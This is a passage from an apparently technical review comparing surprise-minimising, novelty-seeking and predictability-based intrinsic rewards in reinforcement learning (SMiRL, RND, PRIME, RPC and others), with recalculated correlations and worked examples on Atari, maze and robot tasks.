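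Information gain is hard to compute, and PRIME's first way of estimating it failed. Five estimators were supposed to disagree wherever the agent still had something to learn, but they soon agreed almost everywhere, and their disagreement fell to about one ten-millionth. The reward in the experiments came instead from counting how often the agent had already done the same thing in the same situation:

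bonus = 0.405 × tanh²(1/√(N + 1))

where N is the count so far. Before rescaling, something the agent has never done earns 0.235, and something it has done 99 times earns 0.004. The counts are never reset.

### A fifteen-seed rerun of SMiRL

Furutanpey and Dustdar compared PRIME with other methods on small versions of Butterflies, where the agent catches randomly moving insects, and Maze, where it looks for a single exit. Both used a 10-by-10 grid and 100-step episodes, and Butterflies started with six insects. The researchers trained each method with 15 seeds, using the same settings in both environments. In the table below, Disagreement is a novelty-seeking method that sends the agent where the predictions of several models differ. The first results column is the average over all of training, and the peaks are the best average over 20 consecutive episodes.

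| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Butterflies peak | Maze peak (share of episodes reaching the exit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 2.29 | not given | 0 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Agent trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

SMiRL did learn something on Butterflies. It caught 0.42 more butterflies per episode than the random walker, which is 23% of the gap between the random walker and the agent trained on the task. But an agent that ignores the butterflies, walks to the centre of the grid and stays there does nearly as well, catching 2.45 per episode.

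The peaks overstate every method's performance because each is the highest 20-episode average in a run of 2,500 episodes. The random walker's catch varies by 1.21 from one episode to the next, so its 20-episode average varies by about 0.27. Over a full run, chance alone would probably give it a peak of about 3. Disagreement's peak of 2.99 is therefore no sign of skill, while SMiRL's 3.94 is well above that level.

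RND, which seeks novelty, did better than SMiRL in the environment that Hugessen and colleagues built to favour minimising surprise. It caught more butterflies in 14 of the 15 pairs of runs with matching seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. In the earlier study, the surprise maximiser had learned to avoid butterflies. The two agents probably behaved differently because the surprise maximiser compared each screen only with the current episode, in which an emptier map means fewer changes, while RND compares it with everything it has seen in training. A map with one butterfly left is rare for an agent that usually catches two or three, so clearing the map can be novel for RND.

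Disagreement also seeks novelty but caught fewer butterflies than random walking, so the result doesn't show that novelty seeking in general suits this game. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that Butterflies is a mild test of resistance to noise, because each catch removes some of the randomness and the game has no endless source of noise. The small map was also the less favourable one for SMiRL in 2024, when it clearly succeeded only on a map about ten times the size.

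PRIME beat RND by 0.21 butterflies per episode, but its designers built information about the score into its count. It identifies a situation by the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies still alive, which is six minus the score. Every catch moves the agent into situations it has counted less often, which raises its reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that the shrinking number of butterflies is the main source of novelty in this game. They reasonably leave butterfly positions out of the count because the agent can't learn anything from random motion, but including the number alive comes close to telling the agent which event matters.

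In Maze, where nothing similar helped the count, PRIME at its best found the exit less reliably than RND and Disagreement did. SMiRL stayed in place, as it had in 2024. RND worked in both environments with its published settings, so it is the clearest counterexample to the claim that an agent needs a special reward to handle both.

Furutanpey and Dustdar also trained SMiRL for only 250,000 steps on Butterflies and 200,000 on Maze, far fewer than the ten million it had in 2024. More training might have helped SMiRL catch more butterflies, but it is unlikely to have helped in Maze, where SMiRL failed after both 200,000 and ten million steps.

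### When nothing is left to learn

By the end of training, PRIME reached the maze exit in only 4% of episodes. RND and Disagreement, which had reached it every time at their best, also stopped reaching it reliably. Only the agent trained on the task reward kept reaching the exit, in 14 of its 15 runs; in the other run, it never found the exit.

PRIME loses because its bonus and its noise penalty both come close to zero in this maze. The maze has at most 100 cells and five actions, so there are at most 500 combinations to try. In 200,000 steps, the agent can try each one 400 times on average, which brings the bonus down to about 0.001. The maze also contains no randomness, so the noise penalty is close to zero everywhere. The agent then has almost no reason to prefer any cell over another, including the exit. Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted this. They prove that, under certain assumptions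 about how its estimators converge, PRIME's reward tends towards the noise penalty alone as the agent learns the environment.

Butterflies has more combinations to count, because each place and action can occur with seven possible numbers of butterflies. Each of the roughly 3,500 combinations gets about 70 tries in 250,000 steps, and the average bonus late in training was still 0.006. With the ten million steps of the 2024 study, each combination would get nearly 2,900 tries and the bonus would fall to about 0.0001. More training might therefore shrink PRIME's lead on Butterflies and improve SMiRL's result.

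Rewards that reset every episode don't fade in this way. The surprise maximiser in the 2024 study could keep finding the exit because its density model started afresh each episode, which made the far corners of the maze surprising again. Resetting keeps an agent exploring, but it also keeps the agent permanently attracted to noise. Even after the agent has watched a flickering light for a million steps, the light is as surprising as ever at the start of the next episode.

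Furutanpey and Dustdar recommend saving a copy of the agent from its best stretch of training and adapting that copy to a task later. But finding the best stretch in Maze requires recording how often the agent reached the exit, which is the task score. Training could instead stop when the reward fades, which can be detected without the score, but they haven't tested whether this happens while the agent is still reaching the exit.

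## Correlations measured across agents that seek novelty or score

Most of the agents described so far learned from a reward for high or low surprise. Researchers can also look for a link between entropy and task reward by measuring both in agents trained for other reasons and computing the correlation across agents. The most direct measurement of this kind is in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020). Agents with higher entropy tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.54, whereas the surprise-minimising results in Tetris and Doom would have suggested a negative correlation. In three of the four games, though, the positive correlation depends on a single agent that never presses a button.

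### Two billion frames from seven agents

Training a new agent for every objective is slow and expensive. Matusch and colleagues instead trained a few well-known agents once, stored every frame, and later calculated how each agent would have done on several intrinsic objectives. They used four games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and in Seaquest, a submarine fights off sharks and picks up divers. Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game that gives reward only for rare achievements, such as finding a key. The fourth was a Minecraft task that rewards collecting wood.

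Two of the seven agents didn't learn. One pressed random buttons, and the other, the no-op agent, pressed none. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned from the game score. The other four agents used ICM or RND, the novelty rewards that Berseth and colleagues had compared with SMiRL. For each novelty reward, one agent used it alone and another combined it with the score. Every agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game. Minecraft runs more slowly, so each agent tested there played 12 million frames, and the ICM agents were left out. In total, there were 26 agent-game pairs and about 2.1 billion frames.

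Computing the entropy of what an agent saw requires a rule for when two screens count as the same. Matusch and colleagues turned each frame grey, shrank it to 8 by 8 pixels, and rounded every pixel to one of four brightness levels. They counted how often each small image occurred in the agent's whole training history and computed the entropy of those frequencies. The small images still show roughly where the ball, the fish or the skull is.

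With 64 pixels and four levels there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible images, so the number of frames limits the measured entropy. An agent that never saw the same image twice in 100 million frames would have an entropy of ln(100,000,000), or 18.4 nats. For the 12 million frames of Minecraft the limit is 16.3 nats. The random agent reached 16.2 but collected no more wood than PPO did. Almost every frame counted as new, probably because random button presses keep swinging the camera.

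Entropy had a much higher correlation, 0.89, with similarity to human play. Matusch and colleagues measured similarity using recordings of people playing the same games. They divided the number of images that both the people and the agent had seen by the number that either had seen. They suggest that intrinsic objectives may be a better guide than scores for building agents that behave like human players. Part of the correlation follows from how similarity is measured, since an agent that has seen few images can't share many with people.

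They also computed information gain, which correlated with the score at 0.49 when they counted each distinct transition between images once. They reasoned that these games are nearly deterministic, so an agent learns nothing new from a repeat. That reasoning is sensible, but the sign of the result depended on the counting method, since the correlation was −0.44 when they counted every repeat.

### What the no-op agent contributes

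An appendix lists the score and entropy of every agent, so anyone can check how much each one matters. These are the values for Seaquest, in order of entropy:

| Agent | Score per step | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 6.70 |
| Random | 0.155 | 12.42 |
| PPO (score only) | 0.764 | 12.68 |
| ICM with score | 1.738 | 14.62 |
| RND with score | 1.099 | 15.74 |
| ICM alone | 0.179 | 16.66 |
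| RND alone | 0.142 | 17.00 |

The best players are in the middle. RND alone had the highest entropy of all and scored slightly less than random play.

The following recalculation is not in the paper. Leave out the no-op agent, and the other six average 0.679 points per step and 14.85 nats. For each agent, multiply its distance from the first average by its distance from the second, and add up the six products. The sum is −0.844. The squared distances add up to 2.118 for score and 19.36 for entropy, so the correlation is

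−0.844 / √(2.118 × 19.36) = −0.13

Now put the no-op agent back. It is 0.679 points and 8.15 nats below the averages, and it adds 6/7 × 0.679 × 8.15, or 4.75, to the sum. (The factor 6/7 allows for the averages moving when a seventh agent joins.) The squared distances grow to 2.514 and 76.30, and the correlation becomes

3.90 / √(2.514 × 76.30) = 0.28

which is the published figure. One agent has contributed more than the whole of the positive sum. The same recalculation for the other games, and for similarity to human play, gives:

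| Game | Entropy and score, all agents | Without no-op | Entropy and human similarity, all agents | Without no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | about −0.17 | 0.89 | too rounded to compute |

The overall 0.54 is the average of the four figures in the first column of numbers, weighted by how many agents played each game. The same average without the no-op agent is about 0.13.

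These figures don't establish a negative correlation in Seaquest or Montezuma's Revenge. With six agents, the usual 95% interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.85 to 0.76, so almost any relationship is compatible with the data. Matusch and colleagues present the per-game figures only as exploratory, and claim significance for the pooled ones. The Minecraft figure is even weaker evidence. The four active agents all earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 points per step, so the published correlation of 0.98 mostly reflects the difference between agents that act and agents that don't.

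Entropy can be a poor measure of skill, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where RND with the score earned more than 10,000 times as much per step as the random agent but had only 0.31 nats more entropy. Breakout is the exception, with a correlation of 0.72 even among the five agents that learned something, with the random agent also excluded.

Someone who wants to know whether entropy distinguishes good players from mediocre ones should leave the no-op agent out of the sample. But it may be the most informative of the seven agents for someone thinking of training a surprise minimiser, because it has the lowest entropy in every game and scores nothing in any of them, as a dark-room agent would. Its entropy is zero in Breakout, presumably because it never serves the ball, but not in Tetris, where pieces keep falling whatever the player does.

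No agent in the study was trying to lower its entropy by playing well, so we can't tell from the sample whether such an agent would have scored well. The study also measured a different entropy from SMiRL's. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 episodes of Tetris, cycling through four boards in each episode and never repeating a board across episodes. Its entropy is ln 4, or 1.4 nats, within an episode and ln 4,000, or 8.3 nats, over its lifetime. This agent would earn a high reward under SMiRL and count as fairly adventurous under Matusch and colleagues' measure. An agent with a high score can therefore have both high lifetime entropy and low episode entropy.

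### Curiosity in 54 environments

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues used far more games but only one kind of agent, which learned from curiosity alone, that is, from its own prediction errors. The study covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling robot, a four-legged walking robot, two-player Pong and two versions of a maze.

In most of the Atari games, the score rose during training. The agents beat random play in a headline 75% and 70% of games, though the shares were slightly lower over most of training, at about 71% and 67%. Random play is a low bar, and each curve averages only three runs. Still, an agent that isn't given the score would be unlikely to beat random play in about 36 of 48 games unless novelty and score were connected. In a few games the relationship seemed to be negative, and the agent behaved almost as if it were minimizing its score.

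Burda and colleagues recognised that part of such a result could be an artefact. A reinforcement learning agent normally receives a signal when an episode ends and counts all later reward as zero. Because the curiosity reward is never negative, this signal gives the agent a reason to stay alive whatever it is curious about. They point out that a constant reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. Berseth and colleagues had the reverse problem in Tetris, where their rewards were never positive and would have given the agent a reason to die early.

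So Burda and colleagues removed the signal. When the player died, the program kept adding up future rewards into the next game, treating death as a move that led back to the start. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of curiosity reward per step and values each later step at 0.99 of the one before. Staying alive is then worth 100 units. If death ended everything, the agent would lose all 100 by dying. With the signal removed, it instead expects to replay the opening, say 50 familiar steps that earn nothing, before it earns curiosity reward at the same rate again. That future is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 61 units, so the agent loses about 39 by dying.

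The agent still prefers to live, but now only because the start is boring. If it were stuck somewhere that earned 0.5 units per step, staying would be worth 50, which is less than dying would be worth. In practice, the agents learned to avoid dying in the games.

### Why novelty seekers and surprise minimisers both learn to survive

Curious agents and SMiRL agents have opposite objectives, but both have a reason to keep the game going, because dying returns them to the opening screen. A curious agent measures surprise against its whole training history. It has seen the opening screen thousands of times and can predict it easily, so it earns almost no reward there. SMiRL measures surprise only against the current episode, so a sudden return to the opening screen is a large change and lowers the agent's reward.

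In many games, a player who lives longer scores more. An agent that survives to seek novelty and an agent that survives to maintain order will then both collect points, and each will look like evidence that its own objective matches the designer's. This shared effect of survival may explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

Breakout fits this account well. A player who keeps the ball in play scores steadily, and each brick knocked out makes the pattern of bricks a little less familiar, while losing the last life restores the whole wall. Breakout is also the only game in which entropy still correlated with score after the no-op agent was removed. Montezuma's Revenge gives no reward for staying alive, and the correlation disappeared in that game.

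Pong is a useful test because an agent can survive longer without scoring more. Burda and colleagues found that the curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. It had learned to prolong rallies rather than win points. When two curious agents played each other, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down and began to flash random colours.

Survival can't be the whole explanation, because the no-op agent in Breakout apparently never loses a life but scores zero. A player in Super Mario Bros. could also stay safely near the start, yet the curious agent that Burda and colleagues trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game got through 11 levels. They argue that game designers lay out new sights and challenges for players to follow, so seeking novelty leads along the same route as seeking points, which seems right for Mario. Neither study separates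 the two explanations by comparing agents that survived equally long, but Matusch and colleagues released their data, so someone could try this with their agents.

### A television in the maze

If the link between novelty and score depends on how designers build games, researchers should be able to break it by adding something novel but useless. Burda and colleagues did this in a nine-room maze, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a point only for reaching the goal. An agent trained on that point alone did not find the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

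They then recreated the noisy-TV problem by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

The task was the same in both mazes. In the plain maze, seeking novelty leads the agent towards the goal, but in the other it can keep the agent in front of the screen. Across a group of agents, the correlation between entropy and score could easily be positive in the first maze and negative in the second. The random agent's spinning camera in Minecraft is a milder example of the same effect.

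### Correlations in people, and in later agents

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to the 2020 study, compares agents with people. In it, 24 adults and 26 children played Crafter, a simple Minecraft-like game, for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did but not what the game rewards, and saw no score. People with higher state entropy unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. So did people with higher empowerment, which is influence over what happens next. People with higher information gain did not unlock more, possibly because a player can gain plenty of information by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing.

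The entropy result is not fully independent of the score. To keep the number of states manageable, Lidayan and colleagues defined a state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying, and any improvement in food, water or energy. Most people who make a pickaxe enter a state that is new to them because they are now carrying a pickaxe, so unlocking achievements raises this kind of entropy almost by definition. Playing time may also matter, since people could stop early, and those who played longer had more time to both visit states and unlock achievements.

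Lidayan and colleagues also trained agents, with 13 random starts for each method. One agent, APT, received a reward for raising state entropy, but it ended with lower entropy than both the agent trained on achievements and another agent trained to seek novelty. APT's reward used its own internal description of the game, while the researchers measured entropy on theirs. Evidently, an agent's behavior can have high entropy under one description and low entropy under another.

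*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. It compared 24 intrinsic objectives by using each one to choose an agent's experience and training a world model on that experience. It then trained a new policy inside the model and tested it on a task. This measures whether the exploration was useful for the task later, which is an easier test than whether the explorer itself scored. For simulated robots with direct readings from their joints, many objectives did as well as training on the task. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter that the agents played from images, the best objective reached 51% of the performance from training on the task, and many entropy objectives that had beaten random exploration on the robots gave no benefit.

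Two of the entropy methods reward almost the same thing, distance from the nearest states already visited, but represent and sample those states differently. Averaged over nine comparisons, one gave a gain of 25.8% and the other a loss of 1.7%. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) reports a similar contrast within a single method. A bonus for rarely visited states worked best of the four tested when the agent saw a compact code for each square of a grid, but much worse when it saw a picture. A claim that "entropy correlates with reward" therefore needs to specify how the state is represented as well as the game.

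Keller and colleagues found curiosity the strongest family, though no objective was best everywhere. Never Give Up was clearly the best in Craftax. It multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the whole of training, so the agent gets little reward for a familiar opening or for returning to a place it has just left. After 500,000 further training steps on the task itself, its agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch.

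These correlations are observational, so none shows what changing only the entropy would do. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) includes a small experiment of that kind with language models that carry out tasks on a computer. It concerns the randomness of the model's own output, a form of action entropy, so it bears only indirectly on state entropy. Models trained to predict the computer's responses as well as their own actions ended with higher entropy than models trained on actions alone, and solved more tasks in at least one of 16 attempts. The researchers then made the actions-only model's output more random until its entropy matched. Its success rates moved by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional task, so the higher entropy had not caused the better results.

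*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) assumes that the link between novelty and score varies within a single game. Two states can be equally novel even if only one leads to points. The program learns a separate weight for the curiosity reward in each state, and adjusts the weights to maximize the correlation between the weighted reward and the points the agent later earns. This training requires access to the score.

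### When the most varied policy learns less

Correlation studies cover only the agents that researchers happened to train. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyze the best possible agent under each objective. They prove that for several common intrinsic rewards, the policy that earns the most intrinsic reward can learn strictly less than another available policy.

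Their definition of learning less compares each policy's complete record of actions and observations, not its score. One policy learns strictly more than another if someone with only its record could produce a record statistically indistinguishable from the other's, whatever the world is like, but nobody could do the reverse.

Most of the examples use a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays lit, with digits that the agent can change and colours that come up at random by a known rule, but the agent never learns whether the alarm will ever ring. An inspector could fake a player's record by tossing coins for the colours, but a player can't fake an inspector's record, because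 however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. Rewards for unpredictable observations and for empowerment nevertheless favour play, as does a reward for rare observations once the run is long enough.

State entropy has its own, separate example, with three states and no alarm. The agent begins in a starting state and makes one choice that matters. TEST sends it to state 0 or state 1 according to an unknown fact about the world, so the outcome reveals the fact. RANDOM sends it to either state with equal probability and reveals nothing. After that it stays where it is for ever. If p is the probability of choosing TEST, and later time steps count for less by a factor γ, the entropy of the agent's state distribution is

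H = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2), where h(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u)

The function h is largest at one half, so the entropy is largest when p is zero. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always tests has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and one that never tests has 0.95. Every entropy maximiser therefore avoids the test. The entropy here is an average over all the ways a run might turn out. In any single run, the agent that chose RANDOM sits in one state, as the tester does, but its entropy also counts the state it might have been in.

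This could lower task reward. If a designer later offered a point for naming the unknown fact, the tester would always earn it, but the entropy maximiser could only guess and would earn half a point on average.

The proofs are about exact maximisers. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learned by trial and error over many restarts would probably try TEST at some point and find out the answer during training. They also show that information gain is a reliable intrinsic reward when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each of them some probability, because a policy that learns strictly more then always has a higher total information gain. This guarantee fails for the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays. Total information gain over an endless run, without discounting, is two bits for every policy, so it no longer gives the agent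 any reason to inspect.

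## Predictability as an added term beside a task reward

A designer who already has a score for the task doesn't need surprise to replace it. The designer can add the two together:

r = r_task + α r_intrinsic

Here r_intrinsic is higher when the agent's experience is more predictable, and α sets the weight of this term. The agent is now also trained on the designer's goal through the task reward, so the remaining question is whether adding r_intrinsic increases or decreases the task reward it earns.

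### What the weight buys

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, built a small task in which a robot has to cross a room without hitting moving obstacles. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and a collision loses 1. The robot can first press a switch that stops the obstacles, but then reaching the goal earns only 0.95.

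To see what α does, suppose that crossing among moving obstacles has an average surprise of 0.5 nats per step. With the obstacles off, crossing has 0.1 nats, because the motors are slightly noisy, and standing still has none. These are invented figures. The combined score is the task reward minus α times the average surprise:

| α | Cross among moving obstacles | Switch them off, then cross | Switch them off, then stand still |
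|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.00 | −0.05 | 0 |

The best policy changes at α = 0.125 and again at α = 9.5. Each threshold is the reward lost per nat removed. Pressing the switch removes 0.4 nats and loses 0.05 points, or 0.125 points per nat. Standing still removes the last 0.1 nats and loses another 0.95 points, or 9.5 points per nat. Between the two thresholds, the best policy is to press the switch, which makes the crossing much more predictable and loses very little reward. In the experiment, agents with the added term consistently pressed the switch.

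If training always found the best policy, raising α could never raise task reward. Suppose policy 1 is best at weight α₁ and policy 2 is best at a larger weight α₂. Call their task returns R₁ and R₂, and their average surprise H₁ and H₂. Then

R₁ − α₁H₁ ≥ R₂ − α₁H₂ and R₂ − α₂H₂ ≥ R₁ − α₂H₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (α₂ − α₁)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0, so policy 2 has no more surprise than policy 1. The first inequality then gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ α₁(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0, so policy 2 earns no more task reward than policy 1.

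A predictability term can therefore raise task reward only by helping an imperfect learning algorithm find a better policy than it otherwise would, or by producing a policy that does better when conditions differ from those in training.

### Faster learning with SMiRL's reward

Berseth and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding SMiRL's reward to the task reward in four tasks, and set α so that the two terms had similar magnitudes. They hypothesized that this speeds up learning where the task amounts to avoiding unpredictable events.

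In Tetris and TakeCover, the two easier tasks, the agents learned faster with the added term. Adding a novelty reward instead generally made them much worse. The predictability term helped more in DefendTheLine and in Walk, where the simulated humanoid learns to walk: the agents learned substantially faster and died or fell less often. Making the two Doom games harder also widened SMiRL's lead over the other methods.

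All four tasks meet the condition in the hypothesis, so the experiments don't show what happens when a task requires unpredictable events. They also don't show how much of the benefit comes from frequent feedback of any kind, especially in Tetris, where the task reward changes only when the agent loses. DefendTheLine is better evidence that the predictability term itself helps, because its task reward, survival time, already gives frequent feedback if the game awards it at each step.

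In Walk, Berseth and colleagues also loaded the density model with eight 256-frame recordings of walking before the agent took its first step. This further sped up learning and reduced falls. But the recordings total 2,048 frames, so after 256 steps of its own, about eight and a half seconds, the agent has contributed only 11% of the history, and the model still mostly describes the recorded walks. The added term is therefore close to a fixed target and works much like an ordinary reward. The extra gain is better evidence that examples of walking help a robot learn to walk than that predictability does.

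They also suggest, but did not test, that a surprise term might stop an agent from exploiting a badly written score, since exploits tend to involve unusual behaviour. But SMiRL measures surprise only within an episode, so an exploit that the agent used from the first turn would soon stop being surprising. Loading the history with examples of normal behaviour would make the idea more plausible.

### Charging the agent for information

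Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, penalise the information that a policy takes from its observations. Their method, RPC, works in four steps:

1. An encoder, φ, turns each observation s into a short, noisy description z.
2. The policy chooses an action, a, from z alone.
3. A model, m, predicts the next description from the present one and the action.
4. The agent pays for whatever the next observation adds to that prediction.

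With s′ and z′ for the next observation and its description, the reward becomes

r + λ [log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

On average, the bracketed term is the negative KL divergence between the encoder's description and the one the model predicted. If the observation adds nothing new, the penalty is zero. The designer sets a limit in bits per observation, and the program adjusts the weight λ until the agent stays within that limit.

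An agent can save bits by ignoring detail or by avoiding situations that require close attention. In a driving simulator that rewarded speed without collisions, agents with small bit budgets overtook fewer cars. When overtaking was impossible, they left a gap of more than 30 metres to the car ahead, because they needed more bits once another car was within 15 metres. A walking robot took longer steps because it needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground.

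On a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, RPC's simulated two-legged Walker earned 3,562 points. The best alternative compression method earned 1,978 and two others about 530. RPC therefore uses a small budget well, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the budget reduces reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues later ran RPC at two budgets on three standard simulated robots, with five agents for each. Cutting the budget from 5 bits to 2 reduced the return of Ant, a four-legged robot, from 5,640 to 2,085. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, fell from 6,004 to 5,105. The one-legged Hopper scored about the same on both, 2,457 and 2,667.

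Eysenbach and colleagues then tested the trained robots under conditions they had not met in training:

- **Missing observations.** With every observation available, RPC did about as well as the alternatives. As more observations went missing, it kept more of its return by acting on its own predictions.
- **Deliberate interference.** They let an adversary nudge Ant's state in the most damaging direction. This flipped robots that used 3 bits or more, while those that used fewer stayed upright.
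- **Changed physics.** Compressed policies coped better with a heavier body and with less friction. The changes were much larger than in earlier work, because ordinary reinforcement learning already handled smaller ones.

They also prove that an agent which stops observing and relies on its predictions loses at most R_max √(C/2), where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the discounted information used over an episode. The bound is informative only if C is below 2, which is less than 0.02 per step with a discount factor of 0.99. The budgets in these tests were 0.1 bits or more, so the case for RPC's robustness rests on the experiments.

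### Lowering the entropy rate

Jarne Ornia and colleagues wanted predictable robots for a different reason: people and other machines nearby have to anticipate them. They penalise the entropy rate, the long-run average uncertainty about the next state given the states so far. SMiRL instead lowers state entropy, which stays above zero even for a marble that moves predictably back and forth between two slots.

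The entropy rate depends partly on the policy's randomness, which makes it awkward to use as a reward for individual actions. The method uses next-state entropy instead, which never exceeds the entropy rate and equals it when the policy is deterministic. If a deterministic policy minimizes next-state entropy, it also minimizes the entropy rate.

They trained ten agents with PPO at each weight. For these robots, they estimated the entropy rate as the average logarithm of a model's squared error in predicting the next state. A fall of 1 in this estimate means the typical squared error shrank by a factor of about 2.7.

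| Weight | Walker: return | Walker: entropy rate | Ant: return | Ant: entropy rate | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,115 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,633 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

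At the highest weight, Ant's typical squared error was about 1,000 times smaller, but its return had fallen by 60%, to 1,218 points. The robot stayed upright for 986 of 1,000 steps, up from 808. Ant's standard reward includes a point for every upright step, so most of the remaining return may have come from not falling over.

HalfCheetah's return was highest at a weight of 0.25, a gain of 494 points. The added term couldn't raise the return if training were perfect, so it may have helped the algorithm learn. But the gain could also be chance, since it is only about one standard error if most of the variation was between the ten agents. The small gains for Walker and Ant at a weight of 0.05 are even less certain.

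The same term had opposite effects on two simulated drivers. On a highway, it made the agent slow down and stop overtaking. At a weight of 1, the agent's reward per step fell from 0.77 to 0.71, but its episodes lengthened from 24.4 steps to 29.6, presumably because it crashed less. Its total return rose from 18.9 to 20.9. As in SMiRL's tasks, the unpredictable events were largely the ones the designer wanted to avoid. In a roundabout, however, one penalised agent learned to drive through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability. It earned about 18 points, compared with 29 for agents that drove more slowly.

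Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not test whether their robots withstood disturbances. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) aim for robustness to small disturbances by penalising the entropy of the whole action sequence once the state sequence is known. They argue that a complicated policy can pick up accidental links between observations and actions, and that these links break when the environment changes slightly.

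### Robustness from higher state entropy

Ashlag and colleagues made their agents robust by raising entropy instead of lowering it. Their state entropy bonus often got the agents past an obstacle. To compare bonuses fairly, the researchers used the largest weight that reduced normal performance by less than 5%.

They also trained agents to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid, then changed the grid. When a long wall blocked part of it, the state entropy bonus helped far more than an action entropy bonus. It also helped more when the goal moved, especially to a distant cell. When they scattered seven single blocks instead, the action entropy bonus helped slightly more, since small random detours are enough to get around a single block.

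For changes in the reward, they prove an exact result. Suppose an adversary can lower the rewards within a limit ε, and does so where the agent spends the most time. The agent's worst-case average reward is then

average reward + α [H(d) − log S] − ε

where S is the number of states and α also sets how far the adversary can concentrate its changes. If two states each pay 1 point and α is 1, an agent that divides its time equally is sure of 1 − ε. An agent that always stays in one state is sure of only 0.31 − ε. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targets the worst case under changed rewards, and reports a gain of 37.3% on a simulated pen-handling task.

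No such exact result is possible for changes in the environment's dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, the agent loses no reward when the dynamics change, but the entropy bonus still varies from policy to policy. The bonus therefore can't equal the loss from changed dynamics in general, although it may help in practice, as it did with the wall.

These findings are compatible with those on RPC because the disturbances were different. Compression helped robots that could still use their usual behaviour but had worse information or less control, while state entropy helped agents whose usual route or goal was gone. Neither group tested the other's method on its own disturbances, so nobody has shown how a compressed policy performs when a wall blocks its route, though one that had learned a single route would presumably fail.

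An agent could have both kinds of protection. Suppose two corridors of 50 cells each lead to the goal, and the agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose one. Its state entropy over many episodes is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, compared with 3.91 nats for an agent that always takes the same corridor. But the coin toss adds only 0.69 nats to a 50-step episode, or 0.014 nats per step, so the agent remains highly predictable. If a wall closes one corridor, the agent still succeeds half the time.

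SMiRL's reward would give the agent no reason to toss the coin or avoid tossing it, because it visits 50 cells within a single episode either way. Ashlag and colleagues found a related problem with their own bonus. Much of the robustness disappeared when they estimated entropy from only a few episodes at a time. When entropy is estimated from a single episode, the highest-entropy behaviour in a small grid is to take the longest route to the goal every time, so the agent visits more states without learning alternative routes.

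Rewarding entropy can also be dangerous when an option carries a small risk of a large loss. Suppose one branch always gives 10 points, while another averages 9.99 but has a 1% chance of losing 1,000. An agent trained on reward alone takes the certain 10. An entropy bonus can outweigh the 0.01 difference and make the agent take the risky branch about half the time, so it loses 1,000 points in about one episode in 200. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any weight on the entropy bonus, some environment makes the damage to the worst outcomes arbitrarily large. A preference for predictability would help in such environments.

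### When the best option is a gamble

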